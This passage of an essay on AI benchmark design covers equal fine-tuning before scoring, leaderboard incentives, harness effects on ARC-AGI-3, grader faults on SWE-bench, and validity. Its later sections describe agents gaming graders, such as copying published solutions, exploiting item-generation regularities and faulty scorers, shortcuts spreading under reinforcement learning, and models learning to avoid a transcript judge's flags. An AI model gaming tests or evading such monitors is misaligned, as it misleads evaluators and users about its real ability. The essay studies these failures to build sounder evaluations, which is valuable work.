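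They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had disagreed a good deal before the training, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

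Fine-tuning does not seem to have created this agreement artificially, for example by making all the models alike. How well a base model predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning was a good guide to its rank on the benchmarks afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. This suggests that the preparation brought out differences that already existed.

The choice of benchmarks probably favoured the method somewhat. Zhang and colleagues needed at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, which left 37. They kept only two of the nine that require a model to write out its answer, and dropped six others because of anomalies, such as more than a fifth of the models not improving with fine-tuning. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and benchmark rankings are more likely to match when models differ greatly in size than when they have similar scores at the top of a leaderboard.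 But the models covered the same range without fine-tuning, so size alone can't explain the improvement.

After equal training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, compared with 70% before. Models pretrained with more computing power scored higher on that factor. A buyer who plans to fine-tune a model anyway may therefore need only one good benchmark to choose it. But the same result makes it harder for an evaluator to direct developers towards a particular skill. If a reading test and a mathematics test rank models in nearly the same order, it hardly matters to developers which one the evaluator publishes.

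### When a leaderboard can't settle

Equal preparation should also change how developers behave before the test. Chen and colleagues study this with a game in which each developer receives the reward for its rank minus the cost of its effort. The score is

vᵢ = v(θᵢ, Δ + eᵢ)

where θᵢ is the model's latent capability, which the developer cannot change during the game. eᵢ is the extra training that developer i does for this benchmark, and Δ is the training that the evaluator gives to every model. An ordinary leaderboard has Δ = 0. The developers know each other's capabilities, but the evaluator doesn't.

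The results depend on three assumptions about scores:

1. With equal effort, a more capable model scores higher.
2. Each additional unit of effort raises the score by less, until the score levels off.
3. The higher the target score, the more extra effort a weaker model needs than a stronger one to reach it.

The cost of effort, c(e), rises at least in proportion to the effort. Now suppose that nobody does any extra training, so the models stand in order of capability. Let êᵣ be the least effort with which the model in place r could pass the one above it. Its reward would rise from Rᵣ to Rᵣ₋₁, so passing pays if

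c(êᵣ) < Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ

If this holds for any place on the leaderboard, an outcome in which no developer does extra training is unstable, because at least one would want to start.

No other outcome is stable either. A weaker model can't stay above a stronger one because, by the third assumption, the stronger model's developer could take that place with no more additional effort than the weaker model's developer made to hold it. The weakest model must therefore be last. Its developer gets the same reward for last place regardless of effort, and so makes none. The next model up then stays ahead without any effort, so its developer makes none either, and the same reasoning applies to each model up to the top. Only zero effort by everyone could be stable, and the inequality rules that out.

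Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 4, and the second developer can take the lead by spending 2 on training. Doing so leaves it with 10 − 2 = 8 instead of 4. The first developer then retakes the lead with a little training. The second would now be better off not spending the 2, but if it cuts back, the first no longer needs to train either, and the contest can start again. If taking the lead cost 7, the second developer would be left with only 3, so neither would start training.

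So large gaps in reward between neighbouring places cause the instability. Chen and colleagues' theorem implies this, although one sentence in their introduction blames flat rewards. When only first place earns a reward, the pressure is greatest near the top, and when the first ten places earn equal rewards, it is greatest around tenth place. Rewards that decline gradually create less pressure everywhere. Instability is also more likely when scores are close together, as on an old benchmark that every leading model has nearly mastered or a new one on which they all do badly.

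The theorem covers only outcomes in which each developer chooses a fixed amount of effort. Economists often find that players in similar contests do best by varying their effort unpredictably, and the theorem doesn't rule out a stable pattern of that kind. Even then, developers would keep putting effort into the benchmark, so the practical conclusion would change little.

### Why preparation makes overtaking expensive

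The evaluator can't change the rewards, but it can increase the training needed to overtake a rival by giving every model more preparation before scoring. When every model gets Δ units of training, the stronger of two neighbours reaches some score s. The weaker one needs more than Δ units to reach s, and by the third assumption the extra amount grows as s rises. Increasing Δ raises s, so the weaker model then needs more extra training to overtake.

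Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a formula in which the log-odds of a correct answer increase with the logarithm of effort. Leaving out their adjustment for each model's lowest and highest possible scores, it is

log-odds = α + β·ln(1 + effort)

α describes how well a model starts and β how fast it learns. If the stronger model has α₁ and β₁ and the weaker one α₂ and β₂, the weaker one needs extra effort of

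ê = exp((α₁ − α₂)/β₂)·(1 + Δ)^(β₁/β₂) − (1 + Δ)

The next table gives ê for a stronger model that starts at 1.0 and a weaker one that starts at 0.8, with invented learning speeds.

| Preparation Δ given to both | Stronger model learns faster (0.3 against 0.2) | Both learn equally fast (0.3) | Weaker model learns faster (0.3 against 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 88 | 10 | already ahead |
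| 100 | 2,658 | 96 | already ahead |

If passing a rival is worth 50 units of effort, 10 units of preparation are enough to discourage the attempt in the first case, but not in the second. In the third case, the third assumption is false, so the preparation itself reverses the ranking. How well tune-before-test works therefore depends a lot on whether better models also learn faster.

To check this, the researchers trained five sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Training ran for 3,000 steps of eight examples each. The bigger models learned faster, as the theory requires. Without preparation, one of the models could have passed the next with 18 extra steps. After all of them had 3,000 steps of preparation, changing any rank would have taken at least 384,668 steps.

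That second figure comes from extending the fitted curves to about 128 times the length of the actual training. Nobody trained a model for 384,668 steps, and a small error in a curve's slope would change the estimate enormously. The measurements better support the general pattern that gains shrink as training continues and small models need increasingly more training than larger ones.

Chen and colleagues also estimate how much preparation would be enough. If passing the next model is worth ρ training steps and takes ê(0) steps without preparation, the evaluator needs roughly

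Δ ≈ (ρ / ê(0))^γ

where γ is the weaker model's learning speed divided by the stronger one's. For the most tempting pair of Qwen models, they put ê(0) at 13.7 and γ at 0.33. If a higher place is worth 1,000 steps, the answer is only about 4.

The evaluator probably needs more steps when the developers are close rivals. Leading developers use similar methods on similar models, so their γ is probably nearer to 1 than to a third. With γ at 1, the formula gives 73 steps. If a higher place were worth a million steps, as it might be on a famous leaderboard, the evaluator would need about 40 steps with the Qwen figure but 73,000 with γ at 1.

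### What the experiment leaves open

In the Qwen experiment, the researchers use model size as a proxy for capability and assume that all five models had about the same earlier practice. Both are reasonable ways to isolate the effect of effort. But tune-before-test is meant to compare models from different developers with different amounts of earlier practice, and this experiment makes no such comparison. The earlier experiment on older models comes closer to the real problem, since equal training removed a lead that the researchers had created.

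The same team repeated the Qwen training on eight more benchmarks. The three assumptions held in most cases, with a few anomalies. On HellaSwag, no amount of further training would have let a smaller model catch up with a larger one, so developers with models that far apart would have no reason to train for the benchmark. The researchers point out that real competitors' models are closer together.

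Models from different developers may also respond differently to the same training for reasons unrelated to capability. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compares versions of a model with different amounts of pretraining and finds that extended pretraining can make fine-tuning harder. A developer that pretrains a small model unusually long so that users can run it cheaply might therefore rank lower under tune-before-test, even though its model works well as released. Developers could also respond by making models that learn especially well from the evaluator's training recipe. The game leaves this out because a developer in it can only add effort and can't change how fast its model learns.

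### When users get the untrained model

In the stable outcome of the game, developers do no training for the benchmark. Chen and colleagues consider this a success, since in the game such training only raises the score. Developers can then move up only by building more capable models, although the game doesn't cover whether they would.

The conclusion is less attractive if the benchmark tests a skill that users need. Suppose a benchmark measures how well a model works out what a vague request calls for, and that a developer could teach this with 50,000 good examples. Under tune-before-test, the evaluator trains every model on such examples before scoring it. A developer that has already taught its model the skill gets little credit, so it may not bother. The evaluator's private copy of the model would then learn the skill and score well, but users would get the released version, which was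 never trained on the examples.

Giving every model the same preparation weakens developers' reward for practicing on a benchmark. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, this helps users if practice competes with more valuable work, and harms them if practice itself builds a valuable skill. Equal preparation therefore suits a benchmark whose items are only a convenient sample of a wider ability, such as Winogrande's pronoun puzzles. It is much less suitable for a test of a job that users want done, such as repairing software.

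Zhang and colleagues say that a score after equal training measures a model's potential, while an ordinary score measures how ready it is to use. They don't propose to replace ordinary scores, and an evaluator can publish both. Suppose one model scores 80% as released and 84% after equal training, while a second scores 70% as released and 86% after the same training. A company that wants to use a model immediately should prefer the first, and one that plans to fine-tune on its own data should prefer the second. The first model's smaller gain also suggests that its developer did more of the preparation in advance, though the second model may just learn faster.

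Some benchmarks are designed to measure learning from practice. *GDPevo* (2026) tests whether agents improve with experience of business tasks. It has 24 groups of tasks, each with five for training and five for the final test in the same business environment. The designers spread simple rules across the training tasks and combine them differently in the test tasks. If a training task showed the whole procedure, an agent could succeed by copying it, and if the two sets had nothing in common, a failure to improve wouldn't be evidence about the agent's ability to learn. The designers therefore specify in advance what an agent can carry over from training and what will change.

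An evaluator who uses tune-before-test on an ordinary skill has to make the same choice of practice material. In the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, training on MMLU-style questions also removed the gap on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, so the practice data had to match the type of task but not the particular benchmark.

### Models that an evaluator can't train

To fine-tune a model, the evaluator needs either its weights or a service the developer provides for training it. Many of the leading commercial models offer neither in a convenient form. Zhang and colleagues reply that the companies are at fault, and that wider use of the method would give them a reason to make their models trainable. This may persuade a company that expects to do well, but one that already ranks first on ordinary scores has little to gain from allowing a second, less flattering ranking.

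Many newer benchmarks have no practice data either, and Zhang and colleagues ask future designers to provide some. An evaluator with the models' weights can keep this data secret and train the models itself. If the training has to run on the developer's servers, the practice data can leak, just as hidden questions can.

Training every model before scoring it is also expensive. The study of rankings required 4,392 training runs to cover 61 models, 24 benchmarks and three learning rates. Its models had no more than 14 billion parameters, and its training method adjusted only a small part of each one. Its researchers argue that evaluators could save money by running fewer benchmarks, since the rankings agree across them. That would help, but even one benchmark could be too expensive for a university group if it involved a large model and a slow grader.

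Equal preparation is harder to arrange for agents. All but two of the 24 benchmarks in the study let the evaluator compare a few possible answers, and a short course of examples prepares a model well for that. An agent that repairs software may take hundreds of actions, and its developer often trains it by letting it attempt whole tasks in a working computer environment. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the practice that developers can arrange for themselves. It uses 1,535 training tasks for agents and checks them against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The check looks for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning, so that the agent can practise the kind of work being tested without training on the test items. To equalise preparation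 on this scale, an evaluator would have to put every competing agent through a similar programme. There seems to be no published trial of tune-before-test on such agents.

### The same software for every model

An evaluator that can't train the models can at least test them under the same conditions. For agents, these conditions include the harness, which is the software that passes the problem to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's third benchmark, is the best-known example of how much the harness matters. In it, a model plays simple games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

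According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for completing a level is

min(1, (human actions / model actions)²)

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people who had never played the game. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the official leaderboard gave all models the same prompt and excluded custom harnesses. The exclusion was justified because, with a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew about and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score mostly reflected the builders' knowledge.

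A uniform harness can still treat models unequally. In July, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company complained about its model's low official result. The official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises old parts of a long conversation instead of cutting them off. It reported 38.3%, compared with an official score of 7.8% for the same model and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. (A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so the tripling in OpenAI's title probably refers to a different set of games.)

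In response, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all of the company's customers. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if the evaluator reports the settings and the cost.

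In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on its semi-private games, with the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Harness | What the model keeps between actions | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with older parts of the conversation compacted | 99.9% | $19,000 |

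Astra scored 37 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the other harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning was set to "none". In 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

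Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web admits that its own first article did too. But the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra leads by 55 points. The other 37 points of the apparent lead come from the change of harness. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the higher score in claiming that the model has reached the benchmark's ceiling.

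The Standard result is better for comparing models because every model has the same kind of memory. Someone who plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own service with these features switched on will learn more from the other result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses and explains the difference.

The choice also affects what developers build. If only the Standard score counts, developers have a reason to train their models to keep good notes in that harness, a skill that may be of little use elsewhere. If the Provider Adapter score counts, they have a reason to improve memory features that their customers can use, but readers can no longer tell how much of a gain comes from the model. Neither harness equalises training. A developer could raise both scores by having its model practise on thousands of similar games beforehand, and readers couldn't tell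 from the scores how much practice it had.

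## Making skill the cheapest route to a high score

Testing every model under the same conditions makes scores easier to compare, but a developer can still raise its score without building the skill, and has reason to if that takes less effort. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when an evaluator who sees only results can make useful effort the best choice for those being evaluated.

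### When a scoring rule can reward learning

In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities. The evaluator can't see the effort, only some measured results:

Fᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢ·xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the effort the agent puts into activity j, αⱼᵢ is how much that activity contributes to result i, and fᵢ is an increasing function whose slope never rises. The evaluator combines the results into a score, which the agent tries to maximise. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Studying improves both results, while cheating on the test and copying homework each improve only one.

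They define κⱼ as the least effort that could replace one unit of activity j without lowering any measured result. If κⱼ is below 1, a cheaper substitute exists, and no scoring rule that rewards better results will get the agent to put any effort into activity j. If κⱼ equals 1, some weighted sum of the results will get the agent to spend its whole budget on it. (κⱼ can't exceed 1, because an activity can always replace itself.)

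Suppose a coding benchmark measures how many of a model's repairs pass the unit tests and how many the project's maintainers accept. The costs below are invented.

| What the developer pays for | Cost | Gain on the tests | Gain with the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to repair software | $3,000 | 1 point | 1 point |
| Fitting the format that the tests expect | $2,000 | 1 point | none |
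| Fitting the style that the maintainers like | $2,000 | none | 1 point |

Raising either result alone costs more through learning than through fitting, so developers would choose fitting if a benchmark used only one result. But raising both results by one point each costs $4,000 through fitting and $3,000 through learning, so some weightings of the two results will make learning the better choice. The next table shows how much each activity adds to the total score for $6,000.

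| Weight of the tests | Learning | Fitting the tests | Fitting the maintainers' style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 67% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Learning the skill raises a model's score more than fitting the tests does, as long as each result counts for between one third and two thirds of the score. If an evaluator gave the automatic tests 80% of the weight because they were cheap to run, the result would be models that fit the tests.

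If each kind of fitting cost only $1,000, gaining a point on both results by fitting would cost $2,000, κ for learning would be two thirds, and no weights would make learning the cheapest route to a high score. A more complicated formula wouldn't help, because Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a weighted sum can induce any activity that some rule rewarding better results can induce. The evaluator would have to measure something else or make fitting more expensive.

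A second measure helps only if gaming it requires a second shortcut. If a single $2,500 trick satisfied both the tests and the maintainers, it would beat learning the skill however the two measures were weighted. Something similar happened in a Kaggle contest run by physicists from LHCb, an experiment at CERN. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), 673 teams took part, and the organisers had added checks to exclude solutions that made no physical sense. The top teams got around the checks and reached a perfect score. The organisers had expected such tricks and offered a separate prize for the model that physicists judged most useful.

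Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each result, but benchmark evaluators rarely do. Scoring each model on the lower of its two results makes the evaluator less dependent on knowing exactly how much effort each option takes. In the example, the developer then has to raise both results, so it chooses learning whenever that takes less effort than the two kinds of fitting combined. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail rules and to agents that don't fully understand the rule, whose position is closer to that of a developer facing a hidden test.

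### Creative and mechanical effort in a contest

The classroom model has one agent, whereas *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models competitors who can put in two kinds of effort, and an organiser who sees only the combined result. Creative effort, such as designing a new method or adapting one to the structure of the problem, produces something the organiser can use again. Mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings for a standard method, only fits the model more closely to the contest. More able contestants get more out of creative effort, but everyone gets the same return from mechanistic effort.

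Contestants gain something from a good result even without a prize, such as a better reputation. Qiu and colleagues take the work a contestant would do for that gain alone as their baseline. They define a contestant as benchmark hacking if the contest leads it to do more mechanistic work than this baseline but no more creative work. They prove that the least able contestants do this and the most able don't.

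A small example shows why. Let a be a contestant's creative effort, b its mechanistic effort and θ its ability. Its score is θ·ln(1 + a) + 2·ln(1 + b). If each point is worth v to the contestant, and it maximizes v times its score minus its total effort a + b, it chooses a = vθ − 1 (or zero if that is negative) and b = 2v − 1. The weak contestant below has θ = 0.8 and the strong one has θ = 3.

| Value of one more point | Weak: creative | Weak: mechanistic | Strong: creative | Strong: mechanistic |
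|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no contest) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.2 (modest prizes) | 0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 (large prizes) | 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

In the model, steeper prizes reduce hacking. When prizes are modest, the weak contestant only does more mechanistic work, which counts as hacking. When prizes are large, mechanistic work runs into diminishing returns, so some creative work becomes worthwhile.

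However, although fewer contestants meet the definition, mechanistic work doesn't fall. As the value of a point increases from 1.2 to 2, the weak contestant's score rises by 1.4, about 73% of which comes from mechanistic effort. Even for the strong contestant, the share is 40%. An evaluator who wants scores to reflect skill may not consider this an improvement.

"Steeper" also has a narrow meaning here. One list of prizes is steeper than another if every gap between neighbouring places is at least as large. For example, prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are steeper than prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3. Giving all 13 to the winner is not steeper than 6, 4, 3 and 0, because the gaps lower down disappear. Once last place earns nothing, the organiser can make the prizes steeper only by spending more in total, so the theorem is not a reason to move a fixed budget to first place.

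### What contestants' code shows

To compare the model with real contests, Qiu and colleagues collected nearly 1,500 scripts that contestants in 28 Kaggle contests had shared. A language model divided each script into steps and classified each technique as creative or mechanistic. For example, taking the logarithm of a variable counted as mechanistic, while extracting titles such as "Doctor" from passengers' names, as a clue to age and social status, counted as creative.

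The average script contained 13.2 mechanistic techniques and 0.9 creative ones. Within the same contest, contestants with Kaggle's expert status used 0.41 more creative techniques than the others and about the same number of mechanistic ones. Each creative technique was associated with a score about 0.9 percentage points higher, compared with 0.05 points for a mechanistic one.

This fits the assumption that ability matters more for creative work, but the evidence is weak. When a stronger language model rechecked the techniques labelled creative, it agreed on only 63%. Fewer than 3% of entries had public code, and Kaggle awards expert status partly for votes on shared code, so inventive code may have earned some contestants that status. The study also measured success by contest score, so it can't show whether the creative techniques worked better on other problems. Its main regressions don't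 examine prize size, so the advice on prizes rests on theory.

The paper's first version, from April 2026, was about benchmark hacking. The September version uses the same contest mainly to model how employers judge job candidates who use AI. Its new result is that once AI makes mechanistic work productive enough, even the most able contestants stop doing creative work, and the results no longer distinguish them from anyone else. Qiu and colleagues advise employers to set tasks that require people to diagnose unfamiliar systems or reason about trade-offs. Evaluators of AI models could use the same advice, since developers have little reason to invent anything when standard tools solve the task.

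### Steep prizes and unstable leaderboards

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that large gaps in reward between neighbouring places keep a leaderboard from settling. The two models make different assumptions about what extra effort does. In Chen and colleagues' game, capability is fixed and effort only raises the score, so a bigger reward can only lead to more preparation for the test. In Qiu and colleagues' contest, able contestants can respond to a bigger reward by doing work that the organiser wants.

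The contest also includes luck, which Chen and colleagues' game leaves out. Barlevy and Neal's scheme worked only if luck affected the outcome enough. Haupt and colleagues point out that in their contest between two developers, fixed efforts can be stable only if the noise is large enough relative to the gap between the prizes.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, find a related condition for developers that invest in several capabilities to win head-to-head comparisons. With two developers and one capability, a stable outcome exists if

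max σ″(z)/σ′(z) < −f″(x)/f′(x)²

where σ(z) is the chance of winning with a lead of z, and f(x) is the capability that an investment of x produces. If σ is the usual S-shaped logistic curve with steepness k, and f(x) = a·ln(1 + x), the condition becomes k < 1/a. The more sharply the evaluation separates developers, the faster the returns to investment have to diminish. If they don't, there may be no stable set of investments. The same paper finds from Arena's data that the top of the ranking is becoming more crowded, which makes small leads more common and overtaking more tempting.

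Steep prizes make the most sense in a contest whose organiser can pay them and inspect the winning entries. On a public leaderboard, outsiders set the rewards, which are probably already steep. The evaluator's main task there is to make shortcuts difficult, which depends mostly on the grader.

### When the benchmark becomes a training environment

Grading mistakes matter more when developers use benchmark-like tasks for reinforcement learning, because training makes higher-scoring kinds of attempts more common, whether or not the evaluator meant to reward them.

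A benchmark may run a model once on each item, while training may involve millions of attempts. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 happens to use a fault in the grader. A test of 500 items has a 5% chance of including such an attempt, but a training run with a million attempts would produce about 100.

Training would then make the shortcut more common. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by exp(η × its average reward), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1 and one attempt in 1,000 uses a shortcut that always earns full credit.

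| Honest attempts that earn credit | Rounds until half of all attempts use the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 86 |
| 40% | about 115 |
| 90% | about 690 |

Both kinds of grading error speed this up. A grader that accepts wrong work creates the shortcut, and a grader that rejects correct work lowers the average reward for honest attempts. If honest attempts succeed 40% of the time but the grader rejects half of those successes, the shortcut takes over in 86 rounds instead of 115. Real training is more complicated, partly because honest attempts also improve, but a shortcut does the most damage on tasks the model can't yet do.

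Developers know about this risk. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, the developer of the model GLM-5.2 used fixed rules and a language-model judge to catch such behaviour during training and evaluation.

### Five kinds of weakness

The same paper classifies the weaknesses by where they enter the test. It suggests a control for each.

| Weakness | What an agent can use | Control |
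|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A published solution or a well-known best answer | Remove identifying details, so that the agent can't look up the solution |
| Hidden state | Answers, test data or settings that should be out of reach | Keep the grading material physically separate |
| Generation mechanism | Regularities in how a program produces the items | Hide or vary the program's settings |
| Interaction feedback | Scores or error messages that reveal the target | Limit feedback that gives away the score |
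| Evaluation pipeline | Faults in how the grader runs or awards credit | Check submissions, reset the system between runs and try to break the scorer |

A weakness doesn't spoil a score unless it affects the credit. An agent may open a file that should have been hidden and then make no use of it. Conversely, a faulty grader can give full marks to an empty submission from an agent that had no strategy at all. When it is possible to compare the score with the shortcut to a score on the same task without it, the difference measures the inflation:

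G = S(with the shortcut) − S(without it)

In five such comparisons, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is the most a run can score. In one, a program that generated cause-and-effect problems always listed causes before their effects. Using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, although the task was to work out the direction of causation from data.

The researchers used a language-model judge to audit 2,385 records of agents' runs on 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, it classed 331 of 494 successful runs as misleading, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. On AutoLab, the audit found problems in 24 of 36 runs. The share of problem runs was at most 22% in every other group, and five groups had none.

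These rates don't describe agent benchmarks in general. The researchers selected five of the groups because the runs already looked suspicious, and the Frontier Science figure leaves out failed runs. Many of the agents did nothing a user would object to. Finding the right paper is useful research, but it makes the score misleading if the test is meant to measure whether an agent can derive the answer itself.

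### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Graders can also be wrong when agents aren't trying to game them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

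Most of these problems had tests that rejected correct work. In 49, the tests required implementation details that the instructions didn't mention. One test loaded a function by name, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In 26 more, the tests checked for functionality that the instructions had left out. The instructions for one of these described a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

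OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are 16.4% of all 500. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%, not far above the best result at the time, 80.9%. Because of how the problems were chosen, the audit could find tests that reject correct work but was likely to miss tests that accept wrong work, since a problem with a lenient test looks solved.

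Overly strict tests also reward training on the test set. A model trained on the original repair can reproduce the names the tests require, while an equally skilled model that hasn't seen it can only guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark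 because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

In this audit, tests that let incomplete repairs pass were the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Both figures may be too low, since the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag received no closer review.

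The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a level that is hard to reach fairly if 30% of the tasks are broken. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks solved. If only 531 tasks were sound, as the agents' review implies, the model passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Lenient tests can't explain all of these, because the two reviews found only about 30 and 69 tasks, respectively, where leniency was the main fault. To pass the rest, the model must have correctly guessed requirements that the instructions didn't properly state, or have already seen the answers.

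### How grading errors change the cheapest route

The two kinds of error have a combined effect on incentives. Let q be the share of a model's solutions that are correct, r the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and w the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The score is

s = (1 − r)·q + w·(1 − q)

A one-point increase in q therefore raises the score by only 1 − r − w points, or 0.7 points when r is 20% and w is 10%.

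In the example with the maintainers, learning cost $3,000 for a point on both results. If both graders made errors at these rates, gaining a point of score through learning would cost about $4,290. The two kinds of fitting would still cost $4,000 together, or less if the errors made fitting easier. Learning would then no longer be the cheapest route, and correcting the graders would make it the cheapest again, but no choice of weights could.

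### Building a better grader

The evaluator can start by looking for checks with no matching instruction, which may reject correct work, and instructions with no matching check, which may let incomplete work pass. The instructions don't have to state every detail, because nearby code often shows which convention a programmer should follow. OpenAI gave its reviewing agents access to each project's code for this reason.

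A benchmark that tests how well a model handles vague requests can't give complete instructions, so its grader must accept several reasonable solutions. This usually requires human reviewers. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge the whole result. OpenAI describes the benchmark as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

The grader should also run where the agent can't reach it. The evaluator can copy the finished work to a clean system and score it there, so that nothing the agent left running affects the result. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that tune the software that runs language models, argues for building such protections into the test's architecture instead of relying on reviewers to spot cheating. It also calls for a fixed protocol written as code and for comparison with measurements that the agent can't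 influence. Isolation can make a test less realistic, though. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from finding a published answer, but also from reading documentation that any programmer would use.

Hidden checks can vary from run to run, with new inputs or new combinations of requirements. If a solution written to satisfy familiar checks has a 20% chance of passing a new one, it has a 0.03% chance of passing five independent ones. But every extra check can be wrong. If each rejects 2% of correct solutions, and the errors are independent, 20 checks together reject about a third of them. An evaluator should therefore verify each check before adding it.

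Reading the transcripts of agents' runs can reveal shortcuts that the final answer doesn't show. A language model can do a first pass, but people have to confirm what it finds. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, the judge in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine ones. Copying was common in that sample. If only 100 of 1,000 successful runs had copied, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 76 of them along with 150 honest runs, though 12 genuine solutions are too few for a precise estimate. If a developer also uses the judge's verdicts in the training reward, the model being trained may learn to avoid being flagged.

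Before release, the evaluator can test the grader on solutions of known quality. These should include correct solutions that look unusual, plausible but incomplete ones, and empty submissions. If the grader rejects all of 300 independently chosen wrong solutions, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of wrong solutions of that kind. Training a small model against the grader and reading its highest-scoring attempts would probably reveal kinds of wrong solutions that nobody had thought of.

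All this takes a lot of expert time. In the human review of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers assessed each of the 286 flagged tasks, which made 1,430 separate assessments. AI agents can do part of the checking, as with FrontierMath. The evaluator will have to repeat some of the work whenever it changes the tasks or the software around them, and when more capable agents arrive, since they may find shortcuts that earlier ones missed.

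## Checking whether a higher score means more skill

Even a grader that makes no mistakes shows only that a model solved the items on the test. A buyer wants to know how the model will perform on other work. Test designers use the term "validity" to mean how well the evidence supports a claim about that performance.

### What a score can support

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the measurement theorist Michael Kane argues that people validate a proposed interpretation or use of a test score, not the test itself, and that more ambitious claims need more support. Ambitious claims also tend to be more useful. Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* credits Kane with the argument-based approach, in which the evaluator writes out each step from the score to the decision and then looks for weak steps. For a model that scores 64% on SWE-bench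 Verified, the steps might be as follows:

| Step | Claim | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model repaired 64% of the 500 issues | Faulty unit tests |
| Generalisation | It would repair about 64% of other issues of the same kind | Training on the test set |
| Extrapolation | It is good at repairing software | Training on the test task |
| Decision | A company should buy it | Price, rival models, needs that the test leaves out |

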